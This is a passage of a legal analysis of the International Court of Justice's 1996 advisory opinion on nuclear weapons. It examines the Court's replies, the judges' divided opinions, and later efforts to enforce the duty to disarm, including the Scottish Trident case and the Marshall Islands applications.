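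The judges noted in paragraph 62 that the Latin American governments had not objected to these statements. They also noted that the Security Council had not objected to the exceptions in the nuclear-weapon states' promises of April 1995. The Court did not say that this silence made nuclear use lawful, but treated it as a reason for finding no universal ban. Governments that want a prohibition therefore have to contest the exceptions as well as welcome the promises.

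### No general ban in customary law

In paragraphs 64 to 73, the judges considered whether customary international law prohibited the use of nuclear weapons. Opponents of the weapons argued that states had not used them for half a century because they believed doing so was illegal, while defenders of deterrence argued that no occasion to use them had arisen. Because states were profoundly divided on the matter, the judges could not find the *opinio juris*, or shared belief in a legal obligation, that a customary ban requires.

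The General Assembly's resolutions against nuclear use did not establish a legal ban, because many governments had voted against several of them or abstained. Opponents of nuclear weapons argued that the resolutions only applied humanitarian rules that already bound every state, so votes against the resolutions could not undo those rules.

The Court replied in paragraph 72 that the General Assembly, in resolution 1653 of 1961, had inferred from general rules that nuclear use was illegal. The judges reasoned that the Assembly could have cited a specific ban if one had already existed. This defeats the claim that a customary rule specifically banning nuclear use already existed, but it does not address the opponents' other claim, that general humanitarian rules make all nuclear use illegal.

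The judges saw the repeated resolutions as a sign that a very large part of the world wanted an express ban. They called the belief that nuclear use is unlawful "nascent" and said that continued adherence to deterrence was hindering the formation of a customary rule.

### Humanitarian law and the Martens Clause

Because neither treaty nor custom specifically banned nuclear weapons, the opponents' case depended on the general rules of war, which the judges examined from paragraph 74. In paragraph 78 they identified two central principles. A state must never attack civilians, and so must never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. It must also not cause combatants unnecessary suffering, meaning harm greater than its military aim makes unavoidable. In paragraph 79 the judges called the fundamental rules of humanitarian law "intransgressible" and said that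 they bind all states, whether or not they have joined the treaties that contain them.

Most of these rules are older than nuclear weapons, but the judges held that they still apply because they cover every kind of weapon, past and future. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had told the Court that the law of war governs the use of nuclear weapons, so the remaining dispute was over what that law requires.

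The judges also relied on the Martens Clause, named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague peace conference. Under its modern wording, where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants are still protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The clause prevents a government from arguing that anything the treaties don't mention is allowed.

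Lawyers disagree about how far the Martens Clause goes. Some read it as a reminder that customary law continues to apply. Others think it makes humanity and public conscience legal standards of their own. The wider reading would help the non-nuclear majority, because a weapon could be unlawful even though the states that owned it had refused to ban it. The Court called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology, and in paragraph 87 cited it as confirming that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons. It did not say that public conscience had outlawed them.

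### Neutrality and the countries outside the war

The law of neutrality offered the most direct protection to countries that were not fighting. Under Nauru's argument, fallout drifting across a border could be unlawful even if the target was military. Some states went further and argued that neutrality forbids any weapon whose effects cannot be kept within the countries at war.

The Court held in paragraph 89 of its opinion that the principle of neutrality applies, subject to the UN Charter, to all international armed conflicts, whatever weapons the parties use. But it said the principle applies "whatever its content", and did not decide whether that content includes protecting neutral states from fallout. A neutral government could cite the opinion to show that it keeps its rights during a nuclear war, but it would still have to prove that fallout violates them.

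### Why the Court reached no firm conclusion

The judges considered Britain's argument that some limited nuclear strikes might be lawful, and the opposing argument that every use of nuclear weapons was illegal because the blast, heat and radiation could never be confined to soldiers.

In paragraph 94, the Court said that it could not accept the British view that a limited nuclear strike could be lawful, based on the arguments it had heard. None of the states supporting this view had explained precisely when such a strike would be justified, or shown that it would not escalate into all-out nuclear war. The Court had earlier declined to quantify the risk of escalation, but here it counted the lack of an answer against the states defending limited use.

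In paragraph 95 the judges also declined to endorse the opposite view. They wrote that using nuclear weapons "seems scarcely reconcilable" with the requirements of humanitarian law, but that they lacked "sufficient elements" to conclude with certainty that it would break the law in every circumstance.

In paragraph 96, the judges said that they could not lose sight of each state's "fundamental right" to survival, nor could they ignore the practice of deterrence or the conditions that nuclear-armed states had attached to their promises. They then concluded in paragraph 97 that they could not decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons in self-defence when its own survival is at stake.

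### The six replies

Paragraph 105(2) contains the Court's formal answer to the Assembly:

| Reply | Vote | What the Court held |
|---|---|---|
| A | Unanimous | No treaty or customary rule specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons |
| B | 11 to 3 | No treaty or customary rule bans their threat or use comprehensively and universally |
| C | Unanimous | A nuclear threat or use of force that violates Article 2(4) of the Charter and does not meet the requirements of Article 51 is unlawful |
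| D | Unanimous | Any threat or use should also comply with the law of armed conflict, especially humanitarian law, and with treaties and promises about nuclear weapons |
| E | 7 to 7, decided by the president's casting vote | Threat or use would generally be unlawful, but the Court cannot decide about an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival is at stake |
| F | Unanimous | States have an obligation to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and to bring the negotiations to a conclusion |

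Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma voted against reply B. The Court split seven to seven on reply E. President Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria and judges Ranjeva, Herczegh, Shi, Fleischhauer, Vereshchetin and Ferrari Bravo voted for it, while Schwebel, Oda, Guillaume, Higgins and the three who had opposed reply B voted against it. Liam Reinicke (2025), in *The Nuclear Question*, calls the opinion "splintered" on this central point. The seven who voted against reply E had different and partly opposite reasons, so the tie does not mean that half the Court thought nuclear weapons lawful.

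### Reply E, clause by clause

The first of reply E's two sentences begins "It follows from the above-mentioned requirements", meaning those in replies C and D, so the judges were applying the general law on force and warfare. Reply E is therefore consistent with reply B. Most ways of using nuclear weapons can be illegal without a specific ban on the weapons, just as killing civilians with a lorry is illegal although no rule mentions lorries.

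The judges then said that the threat or use of nuclear weapons "would generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. They did not define "generally". It might mean that most uses are illegal but a few unusual ones, such as a strike far from any civilians, are not. It might instead mean that all uses are illegal except perhaps when a state's survival is at stake, which the opinion addresses in its next sentence. The first reading fits paragraphs 94 and 95 better, because the judges could not say there that every limited strike would be unlawful.

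The second sentence attributes the Court's uncertainty to "the current state of international law" and the "elements of fact" available to it, either of which could change. States might later agree on a clearer rule, or another court might receive better evidence about the weapons and their effects.

The Court then said that it "cannot conclude definitively" whether threatening or using the weapons would be legal. Lawyers call this a *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear". In the Lieber Institute's *Is Nuclear Weapons Law Stopping the Nukes?* (2025), Boothby and the German law professor Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg note that the opinion drew heavy criticism for this. They doubt that the Court would reach a different result today, because states remain divided. The Court's statement cannot fairly be read as permission to use nuclear weapons or as a prohibition in all cases.

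The doubt applies only in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence". A state that is losing a war it started would not normally qualify, because self-defence is a response to someone else's armed attack.

The final condition is that "the very survival of a State" is at stake. The judges did not say whether survival means a state's independence, the lives of its population or the continuation of its government. Paragraph 97 concerns the survival of the state using the weapons, but reply E refers to "a State", which could be an ally. The uncertainty may therefore extend to a nuclear-armed country defending an umbrella state.

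It is also unclear who decides whether a state's survival is in danger. In practice, the government with the weapons would decide first, and any legal review would come after the weapons had been used. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law allows use in a "catastrophic crisis to the existence of the state and safety of the people". The Korea Times places this condition exactly in the area that the Court left open. A government can put such a condition in its law without showing that it would judge a crisis soundly.

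But the exception is narrower than what some governments had claimed. In paragraph 66 the judges recorded that states defending deterrence reserved the right to use nuclear weapons against an armed attack on their "vital security interests". A country can have vital interests in a shipping route or a distant base even if its survival doesn't depend on either. The survival exception in reply E doesn't cover threats to defend such interests, so the reply's first sentence applies to them.

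### Case one: a strike on warships at sea

Suppose one state attacks another, and the defender fires a low-yield nuclear weapon at the attacker's warships far from land. The defender's survival is not in danger.

The defending state must first show that a nuclear strike on the fleet is necessary and proportionate self-defence, which would be hard if conventional missiles could stop the fleet. The target itself raises less difficulty. *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities* (Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg, 2021) explains that warships are by their nature military objectives, but notes that other countries' ships continue to use the high seas during a war. The defender would have to consider any merchant or fishing vessels nearby, because the civilians on board would still be protected from indiscriminate or disproportionate attack.

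It would then have to consider the sailors' injuries, the environment and any fallout reaching neutral countries. The sailors are lawful targets, but burns and radiation sickness might cause them more suffering than the military aim makes unavoidable.

The survival exception would not help the defender, so whether the strike is lawful depends on the word "generally". A strike of this kind is the best candidate for a lawful nuclear attack, but the Court did not find it lawful. A government relying on the example would still have to answer the objection about escalation.

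The definition of an indiscriminate attack in Additional Protocol I offers another possible answer. It includes attacks whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg argued in 2025 that if this definition is customary law, every nuclear attack would be indiscriminate. That would make even the strike at sea illegal. But their conclusion depends on whether the definition binds states that have not accepted it for nuclear weapons. For a small explosion over an empty ocean, it also depends on how far the radiation would spread.

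### Case two: a strike on a city by a state facing destruction

Suppose an invader is about to destroy a nuclear-armed state, which responds by firing a nuclear weapon at one of the invader's cities. The state is acting in self-defence and its survival is at stake, so the case appears to meet the conditions in reply E's second sentence.

The humanitarian rules in paragraph 78, however, forbid a deliberate attack on the city's population. Even if the state aimed at a military headquarters inside the city, the weapon would probably kill civilians over a wide area. The Court called the fundamental humanitarian rules "intransgressible" and made no exception for a country that is losing a war.

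Whether reply E leaves the legality of this attack open depends on what the judges were unsure about. On one reading, they doubted only whether any nuclear strike, in some extreme case, could comply with humanitarian law. A strike on a city's population could not comply, so it would remain illegal. On another reading, they doubted whether humanitarian law still prevails when a state faces destruction, in which case even the strike on the city might be lawful.

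The first reading has more support than the second. In paragraph 42 the judges required even a proportionate act of self-defence to comply with humanitarian law, and in reply D they all agreed that any threat or use of nuclear weapons should comply with it. Baldus also reads the opinion this way, writing for the European Leadership Network that the judges could not agree that compliance was impossible in every conceivable circumstance. Paragraph 96 gives some support to the second reading, because the judges raised the right to survival there after they had finished discussing humanitarian law, as though it were a further consideration weighing against that law.

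If the invader had already destroyed one of the defender's cities, the defender might call its own strike on a city a reprisal, and the Court did not decide whether that would make the strike lawful. Otherwise, on the better reading, the strike would be unlawful, and so would a peacetime threat to carry it out. A deterrence policy that relies on destroying cities is therefore harder to defend legally than one limited to remote military targets, although the threat to cities may be more frightening.

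### The duty to complete disarmament

In paragraphs 98 to 103 the judges took up nuclear disarmament, which the Assembly had not directly asked about. They warned that continuing disagreement over the legality of such deadly weapons was bound to harm international law and the stability of the international order. Complete nuclear disarmament seemed to them the best way to end this disagreement, so they turned to Article VI of the NPT.

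In paragraph 99 the judges held that Article VI obliges states to achieve "a precise result", nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, by negotiating in good faith, and not merely to attempt negotiations. In paragraph 100 they described this as a twofold duty to pursue negotiations and conclude them. All fourteen judges endorsed this duty in reply F, including those who disagreed about whether nuclear weapons could ever be used lawfully.

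For the non-nuclear states, this was a stronger result than reply E. A nuclear-armed state could say that its weapons were for the extreme case the Court had left open, but if it was a member of the NPT, it still had a duty to negotiate their elimination. Baldus emphasises that the Court treated disarmament as a legal obligation that requires action.

The judges did not set a deadline, order any particular negotiation or say how long talks could go on without agreement before a state was in breach. A government could accept the duty and still argue that conditions were not yet right. No state can guarantee that negotiations among many will succeed, so it is also uncertain how a court would assign responsibility if they failed.

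It is also unclear whether the duty binds states outside the NPT. The judges said that it "formally concerns" the treaty's members, then numbering 182. They added that virtually all states had been involved in unanimous General Assembly resolutions on disarmament, beginning with the first, on 24 January 1946, and that realistic disarmament requires all states to cooperate. Reply F does not mention the treaty or limit the obligation to its members. Opponents of nuclear weapons could argue from this that the duty had become customary law and also bound India, Pakistan and Israel, which had never joined the treaty. But the Court did not say so expressly, so those three governments could deny it.

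## How the judges disagreed about consent and survival

Reply E passed only on Bedjaoui's casting vote. Its first sentence dealt with general illegality and its second with a state whose survival is at stake, but the judges had to vote on the two together. A judge who accepted one sentence and rejected the other could explain this only in writing. All fourteen judges wrote something, and the International Court of Justice lists five declarations, three separate opinions and six dissents.

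Bedjaoui noted that the vote did not split along geographical lines. It also did not separate the judges from nuclear states from the rest. The Chinese and Russian judges voted for reply E, while the American, British and French judges voted against it, as did those from Japan, Guyana, Sri Lanka and Sierra Leone.

### Seven votes against reply E

Three of the seven wanted a prohibition without exceptions. Shahabuddeen agreed with the first sentence of the reply except for the word "generally", but voted against the reply because of the second (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, 1996). Koroma also objected to the second sentence (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma*, 1996). According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the opinions, he thought the use of nuclear weapons was unlawful in any circumstance. Weeramantry held that both the threat and the use of nuclear weapons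 are always illegal, and regretted that the Court had not said so.

The other four had different complaints. Schwebel thought that fifty years of state practice supported the legality of threatening or using nuclear weapons in some circumstances (*Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel*, 1996). Guillaume believed that international law could not deny nuclear weapons to a state with no other means of survival, and regretted that the Court had not said this openly. Higgins objected mainly to the Court's reasoning, which she found incomplete and unclear (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins*, 1996). Oda saw the request as a political attempt to promote the elimination of nuclear weapons. He thought the Court should have declined it, and took the equivocal wording of reply E as proof.

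### Did ten judges support general illegality?

Supporters of the opinion often add the three judges who wanted a complete prohibition to the seven who voted for reply E. By this count, ten of the fourteen judges thought the use of nuclear weapons at least generally unlawful. Some campaigners made stronger claims. Trident Ploughshares' *And now, abolition* stated that a clear majority came "within a hair's breadth" of declaring nuclear weapons illegal in any circumstance. Hunt, an American lawyer, wrote that the Court had "banned the bomb".

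The count of ten is right for the first sentence of reply E, and may be too low. Schwebel called the conclusion that nuclear use is generally unlawful "not unreasonable", and Guillaume thought that nuclear weapons of mass destruction could be used lawfully only in extreme cases. Higgins expected that states could rarely use the weapons lawfully, but she refused to call their use "generally" unlawful because she did not think the word had a clear legal meaning. Some of the seven votes in favour also came with reservations. Herczegh thought the opinion could have summarised the law more accurately, but voted for reply E because he did not want to distance himself from the many conclusions he shared.

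The written opinions show only three certain votes for declaring nuclear use unlawful in every case, and three for declaring it lawful in some extreme ones (Schwebel, Guillaume and Fleischhauer). This count does not support the claim that a majority almost endorsed a total ban. Fleischhauer voted for reply E but believed that nuclear weapons could remain a justified last resort for a state facing destruction. Vereshchetin also voted for it but thought the law was inconclusive. Hunt's claim is even harder to defend, because eleven judges agreed in reply B that no comprehensive ban existed.

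### The Lotus argument

The *Lotus* judgment of 1927 concerned a collision at sea between a French and a Turkish ship. Turkey prosecuted a French officer, and France argued that Turkey needed a legal rule allowing it to do so. The Court's predecessor held that Turkey needed only the absence of a rule forbidding it. Applied to nuclear weapons, the argument runs:

1. Rules of international law bind a state only if the state has accepted them.
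2. A state may therefore do anything that no such rule forbids.
3. No rule that the nuclear-armed states have accepted forbids the threat or use of nuclear weapons.
4. Nuclear-armed states may therefore threaten or use them.

In paragraphs 21 and 22 of its opinion, the International Court of Justice responded to the third premise without contesting the first two. The nuclear-armed states accepted that humanitarian law bound them, and its rules might forbid the use of nuclear weapons without mentioning them, just as a law against poisoning covers a poison invented after the law was passed. This reply holds even if all international law rests on consent.

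But the Court could not avoid the second premise altogether, because it left the extreme case of self-defence undecided. Guillaume reasoned that if the law gives no guidance in that case, sovereign states remain free to act as they think fit, so the Court had implicitly recognised that deterrence is legal. Shahabuddeen opposed reply E partly because he saw that it could support this inference.

Bedjaoui rejected the inference because, in his view, the Court had only recorded an uncertainty. IPPNW (2023), the physicians' organisation that had helped to lead the World Court Project, quotes him as insisting that the Court's inability to go further had not "opened the door" to recognising nuclear use as legal. Guillaume's conclusion requires a finding that no rule forbids nuclear use in the extreme case. A court that cannot tell whether such a rule exists has not made that finding, so on Bedjaoui's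 account the third premise remains unproven.

Reply E gives some support to each reading, because the court expressed doubt about both the law, which suggests a gap in the rules, and the facts, which suggests a gap in the judges' knowledge.

### Can sovereignty include a right to endanger mankind?

Shahabuddeen challenged the *Lotus* principle more directly. He recalled a story from Herodotus in which King Cambyses of Persia asked his judges whether he could marry his sister. They found no law that allowed it, but they found one that allowed the king to do whatever he pleased. Shahabuddeen suggested that a court relying on *Lotus* here would be saying that no law lets a state destroy the planet, but that sovereignty does.

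He offered four ways to avoid that result. Two of them accept that a state may do whatever is not forbidden, and find a prohibition in the UN Charter:

- An act that could wipe out mankind would also destroy neutral states. It could not count as self-defence, so the Charter's ban on force would apply.
- The Charter assumes that mankind and civilisation will continue. It therefore prohibits acts that would defeat that assumption.

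The other two limit the *Lotus* principle itself:

- The 1927 judges described states as "co-existing independent communities". A state has its freedom only as one member of that community, so its freedom cannot include a right to destroy the community. No rule is needed to take such a right away, because the state never had it.
- The 1927 judges were deciding who could prosecute a ship's officer, and states would have gone on existing side by side whichever way they ruled. Their principle should not extend to acts that could end every state. For such acts a state needs positive authority from the law, and the Court had found none.

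Shahabuddeen argued that every use of a nuclear weapon, even a small one fired at a submarine in the middle of an ocean, carries some risk of setting off events that would end mankind. He thought it would be absurd to wait and see whether a particular strike destroyed the human species before deciding that it was unacceptable. He added that the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty looked forward in its preamble to eliminating all nuclear weapons, without exempting small or "clean" ones.

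Shahabuddeen's answer needs to explain how much risk is too much. A country that uses conventional weapons against a nuclear-armed invader could also cause escalation, yet few lawyers would deny its right to fight back. The Court declined to estimate the risk of escalation, and so did Shahabuddeen. His argument is most persuasive against a large nuclear war, but even defenders of deterrence accept that some nuclear attacks would be illegal. Schwebel wrote that a use of nuclear weapons that could kill many millions and make much of the earth uninhabitable could not be lawful.

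### How much weight to give the practice of deterring states

Schwebel described the case as a "titanic tension" between what states did and what legal principle required. For fifty years, nuclear-armed states had built the weapons, kept them constantly ready to launch, planned for their use and, in a few crises, threatened to use them. He rejected any comparison with a lone persistent objector because these states were the five permanent members of the Security Council, supported by many allies. Together they represented most of the world's military and economic power and much of its population.

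Schwebel also argued that other governments had acquiesced in the practice. In 1995, 175 states had extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, knowing that five of its members relied on deterrence. He acknowledged that most non-nuclear states had protested vehemently while they acquiesced. He therefore argued only that their acquiescence prevented a shared belief in illegality from developing into a customary rule, not that it made nuclear use lawful.

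Judge Shi disagreed, although he voted for reply E. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of his declaration, he regarded deterrence as a policy instrument of certain states, with no legal value in forming a customary rule on nuclear use. He therefore thought that judges should not take it into account when stating the existing law. He added that the states practising deterrence, however powerful, were only a fraction of the community of states, and that overemphasising their practice would violate the principle of sovereign equality.

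Shi's objection is strong against Schwebel's appeal to military and economic power, since a state's wealth is not evidence of what the law is. But Schwebel did not need that appeal. Nearly half the states that took part in the vote on resolution 1653 opposed it or abstained, which is too much dissent to ignore even if every state counts equally.

Shahabuddeen thought that practice since 1945 could not settle whether the use of nuclear weapons was prohibited. If a prohibition already existed in 1945, the opponents of nuclear weapons had objected enough to stop the deterring states from undoing it by their practice. If none existed, the deterring states had objected enough to prevent a new one. He therefore thought the answer depended on what the law had been at the start of the nuclear age.

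He believed that general principles, such as the rule that warring states do not have an unlimited choice of weapons, already prohibited nuclear use and did not need a separate *opinio juris* for each new weapon. Schwebel, by contrast, thought the 1961 resolution was inconsistent because the General Assembly declared nuclear use illegal and then asked about a convention to prohibit it. Shahabuddeen pointed out that in 1946 the Assembly had declared genocide a crime under existing law in the same resolution that called for a treaty against it.

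This is a better reply to Schwebel than Shi's, because it does not require judges to ignore what powerful states do. It moves the dispute to the older humanitarian principles. Schwebel agreed that these principles govern nuclear weapons, but not that every use would violate them.

### Schwebel's example from the Gulf War

Schwebel supported his view with an example from the 1991 Gulf War, in which an international coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. Iraq took a warning as a nuclear threat, which may have deterred it from using chemical and biological weapons against coalition troops. Schwebel called the threat "not only eminently lawful but intensely desirable".

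The 1991 warning shows why a government might value a nuclear threat even against a much weaker enemy. It is less useful as evidence of law. Iraq may have had other reasons for not using chemical weapons, and under the Court's test a threat that works is still illegal if carrying it out would be. Applying that test to the warning would require knowing what nuclear strike, if any, would have followed a chemical attack.

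The case also does not fit easily within the exception in reply E. Iraq had annexed Kuwait, so Kuwait's survival was arguably at stake, but that of the United States was not. If the exception covers only the state that uses the weapons, an American nuclear strike on Iraq would have fallen under the general rule of illegality.

### Higgins's charge that the Court refused to decide

Higgins accused the Court of declaring a *non liquet*, or declining to rule, on the main issue. She thought this was inconsistent because the judges had dismissed complaints that the question was too vague to answer, then cited uncertainty about the law and the facts as their reason for not answering it.

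Higgins's second complaint was that the Court had listed the humanitarian rules without applying them, and she outlined how it could have done so. Some opponents of nuclear weapons had argued that burns and radiation sickness are so terrible that they must count as unnecessary suffering. Higgins replied that this rule protects soldiers and requires weighing their suffering against the military need for the attack, so even horrifying injuries do not by themselves prove that the suffering is unnecessary. She also noted that an attack on a military target is illegal if the expected civilian casualties are excessive compared with the military advantage.

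She concluded that a nuclear strike that killed huge numbers of civilians could pass this test only if there was no other way to eliminate the target and the advantage concerned the very survival of a state, or saving its population from vast and severe suffering. She also recognised how cold this reasoning can seem. IPPNW quotes her asking whether a judge who analyses such concepts has "lost sight of the real human circumstances".

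Higgins thought that reply E conceded more than the nuclear-weapon states had asked for, because she read it as allowing that a strike might violate humanitarian law and still be lawful if a state's survival was at stake. Bedjaoui, whose casting vote carried the reply, read it differently. The International Court of Justice reports his view that even a threat to a state's survival cannot release that state from the "intransgressible" humanitarian rules.

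Other dissenters also denied that the law had a gap, though they would have answered the question differently. Schwebel complained that the Court had discovered "that it has no opinion" on the supreme issue of the age, and said it should have used its discretion to decline to give an advisory opinion. Koroma said that the relevant law was ample and precise and led to a complete prohibition.

Shahabuddeen argued that a gap in the law was logically impossible. If states need no permission to act, the absence of a ban makes nuclear use lawful, and if they do need permission, the absence of an authorisation makes it unlawful. His argument shows that the Court could not remain neutral about *Lotus* if it found no applicable rule, but not that the judges knew enough to say whether humanitarian law forbade every small nuclear strike.

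Vereshchetin defended the Court, reasoning that judges who give an advisory opinion have no dispute to resolve, so they should report that the law is inconclusive and leave states to improve it. Shahabuddeen replied that the same law applies in an advisory case as in a lawsuit. *The 1996 Nuclear Weapons Advisory Opinion and Non Liquet in International Law (2008)* notes that Higgins's charge revived an old theoretical debate about whether international law is complete.

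Vereshchetin's defence holds where the law has a real gap, but the Court had not done enough analysis to show that there was one, because it had decided at the outset not to examine scenarios or types of weapon. Higgins's criticism of its method is therefore hard to answer, even for someone who thinks its caution was justified.

### Neutral peoples and later generations

Weeramantry based his case for total illegality partly on the harm a nuclear war would do to people who had no part in it. His list of the weapons' effects, as summarised by the International Court of Justice, includes damage to neighbouring states, genetic damage, and harm to later generations over thousands of years. He argued that using nuclear weapons would break existing rules, including the principle against damaging neutral states. He also argued that no credible legal system could contain a rule permitting an act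 that might destroy the civilisation it belonged to. He said such a rule might suit a suicide club, a comparison that also raises the problem of consent, since members of such a club have chosen to join.

Shahabuddeen gave a more detailed argument about neutral countries. A 1907 Hague convention states that "the territory of neutral powers is inviolable". Defenders of deterrence answered that this rule was meant to stop armies from invading or bombarding neutral countries. They added that there was no known case of a warring state being held responsible for damage on neutral soil from a lawful attack elsewhere.

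Shahabuddeen thought this proved little, because before nuclear weapons an army could hardly damage a neutral country without entering or bombarding it. Radiation is part of how the weapon harms people, not a remote consequence like a neutral country's loss of trade, and it causes the same suffering on either side of a border. He accepted that neutrality does not protect a country from every effect of a war, so some threshold of harm is still necessary, as it was in the dispute over French fallout.

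He extended the point to people not yet born. Fallout can cause new injuries long after an explosion, so he described nuclear war as a war by the present generation on later ones. By the time the victims are born, their country and the attacker's may be at peace.

### Can a state's survival justify destroying others?

The judges gave survival different roles. Guillaume thought no rule could take away a state's right to defend itself by the only means left to it. Fleischhauer thought self-defence and humanitarian law were principles of equal rank, so neither should completely override the other. He would have allowed nuclear use only as a last resort and only if it was proportionate, a margin he called extremely narrow. Higgins treated survival as a very important military advantage to be weighed within humanitarian law. Bedjaoui thought it would be rash to put the survival of one state above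 that of humanity.

None of these positions convincingly justifies destroying countries that are not at war. Self-defence is a right to resist an attacker, and a neutral country has attacked nobody. If every state has a right to survive, as the Court recognised, a warring state cannot use its own survival as a reason for destroying a neutral one.

Destroying several other states to save one would be disproportionate, so a defender of nuclear use could not justify it by saying that the harm to neutral countries was unintended. Higgins noted that even in conventional war, foreseen civilian deaths must be proportionate if the law is not to treat them as an intention to attack civilians.

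The defender could also say that deterrence protects neutral countries by preventing major wars. That may be a reason to maintain a threat, but it is not a reason to carry it out, because by then deterrence has failed. Retaliation also cannot save an attacked state that has already been destroyed.

A much smaller strike is easier to defend. If a state facing destruction could stop an invasion with one low-yield weapon, and the only effect abroad would be a slight and temporary rise in radiation, it might reasonably impose that risk on its neighbours and compensate them afterwards. But the state could not easily know in advance that the fallout would be slight and that the enemy would not respond with nuclear weapons. The government making that judgment would also have the strongest reason to be optimistic. Koroma objected to reply E because it left the states that might use nuclear weapons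 to judge whether their own use was lawful.

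## Attempts to enforce the duty to disarm, 1996 to 2018

None of the nuclear-armed states gave up deterrence after the 1996 opinion, and their governments could quote part of reply E in support. In November 2001 a member of the House of Lords asked the British government what the Court had ruled on the use of nuclear weapons. The minister, Baroness Symons, replied in one sentence (Hansard 2001) that the Court "cannot conclude definitively" whether nuclear use would be lawful when a state's survival is at stake, but she left out its finding that nuclear use would generally be unlawful.

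Non-nuclear states put more weight on reply F, the unanimous finding that states have a duty to complete disarmament negotiations. In December 1996 the General Assembly called on all states to fulfil this duty by starting talks in 1997 on a convention to ban and eliminate nuclear weapons. None began that year. The Assembly has passed a similar resolution every year since, according to the International Court of Justice's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016).

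### The thirteen steps of 2000

At the NPT review conference of May 2000, the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals completely. A group of non-nuclear governments called the New Agenda Coalition, which included Ireland, Mexico and South Africa, had pressed them for a firmer commitment. The undertaking was one of thirteen "practical steps" for carrying out Article VI in the Final Document, which the conference adopted by consensus.

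In other, more specific steps, the members agreed to bring into force the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, to make disarmament irreversible, to preserve the 1972 treaty limiting American and Russian missile defences, and to give nuclear weapons a smaller role in security policies. They also promised to report regularly on Article VI, and referred to the Court's opinion in that step.

The thirteen steps supplied some of the detail that Article VI lacks, so other governments could check whether a particular promise had been kept. But few of the steps had deadlines, and they were set out in a conference document, not a treaty. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002 and told other NPT members that it no longer supported all thirteen steps. The United Kingdom later replaced a planned ceiling of 180 warheads with one of 260. *Legality Under International Law of the United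 Kingdom's Nuclear Policy* (2021) concluded that the increase would breach Article VI. The lawyers Christine Chinkin and Louise Arimatsu wrote it for CND, a British disarmament campaign, and no court had requested it.

### The Scottish Trident case

Britain carries its nuclear weapons on Trident missile submarines based on the west coast of Scotland. In June 1999 three protesters, Angie Zelter, Ulla Roder and Ellen Moxley, boarded a floating laboratory on Loch Goil that supported the submarines, and damaged its computers and acoustic research equipment. Prosecutors charged them with malicious damage, as the High Court of Justiciary's *Lord Advocate's Reference (No. 1 of 2000)* recounts. They argued in their defence that deploying Trident broke customary international law and that they were entitled to act against it.

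Sheriff Margaret Gimblett, the trial judge at Greenock, heard expert witnesses on international law and directed the jury to acquit. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, she thought the women were justified in believing that Trident "could be construed as a threat" and so infringed customary law. The Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief prosecutor, then asked the High Court of Justiciary, the country's supreme criminal court, for a ruling on the law. The ruling could not undo the acquittals, but it would guide later trials.

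O'Neill argued on Moxley's behalf, in *Submission by Aidan O'Neill QC*, that the core of the 1996 opinion was that any threat or use of warheads as powerful as Trident's was unlawful, because nobody could confine their effects in space or time. The protesters did not rely on a general ban on nuclear weapons, which the Court had said did not exist. The Crown replied in the Lord Advocate's *Note of Argument for the Petitioner* that Britain was making no threat, and that the Court had not questioned possession or deployment.

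Lords Prosser, Kirkwood and Penrose ruled against the protesters on 30 March 2001. The summary in LCCSA's *HM Advocate v (1) Angela Zelter* (2001), published by an association of London solicitors, gives two reasons for holding that deployment was lawful:

- The rules on which the protesters relied prohibited the threat or use of nuclear weapons in wartime, and Britain was deploying Trident in peacetime.
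- Deployment had a menacing element, but without a specific target it was not a "threat" in the sense of customary law.

The first reason is not enough by itself, because the UN Charter's ban on threats of force also applies in peacetime. The ruling therefore depends heavily on the second reason. The 1996 opinion gives that reason some support, because the Court made the legality of a threat depend on the use a state has in mind, and no one can tell from a routine submarine patrol what that use would be.

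The protesters could still argue that a Trident warhead would be indiscriminate wherever it landed, so a judge could find that firing it was illegal without knowing the target. The 1996 judges had not accepted this about nuclear weapons in general, but they had not examined warheads of any particular size. The Scottish ruling also favours governments that rely on deterrence, because they can make their readiness to fire clear enough to frighten an enemy while keeping their plans too vague to count as a threat. A critique published by the Acronym Institute objected that deployment carries a continuous risk of use.

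The judges said they would take full account of the World Court's opinion but were not bound by it. They answered no to all four of the Lord Advocate's questions, which Trident Ploughshares' *Background Briefing* reproduces. They held that witnesses may not give evidence about the content of customary law, which is a matter for judges, and that no rule of that law justifies a private person in damaging property out of opposition to Britain's nuclear weapons. They also held that an accused person's belief that she was acting lawfully is no defence to these charges, and that there is no general defence of preventing someone else's crime. Even a protester with a better argument about Trident would therefore have had trouble using it in a criminal trial.

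A 1964 case about protesters at an airbase posed another possible obstacle. In that case, the senior British judge Lord Reid had said that nobody may challenge the disposition and armament of the armed forces in court. The Crown did not raise this point against the three women, but Weiss (2001), in *Confusion Confounded*, noted that the judges chose to mention it anyway as an important issue that might still be open.

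### The Marshall Islands sues nine states

On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons from 1946 to 1958, filed applications at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states. It argued that they had failed to carry out the duty, stated in reply F of the court's 1996 opinion, to pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament. It did not ask for compensation for the tests.

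Only three of the nine, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan, had made general declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction. The Marshall Islands had deposited its own declaration exactly a year before it sued. It invited the United States, Russia, China, France, Israel and North Korea to accept jurisdiction for these cases alone, and none did, so the Court never entered those six applications on its list of cases. France had withdrawn an earlier general declaration in 1974, during the dispute over its atmospheric tests, and the United States had given notice in 1985, while Nicaragua was suing it, that it was ending its own.

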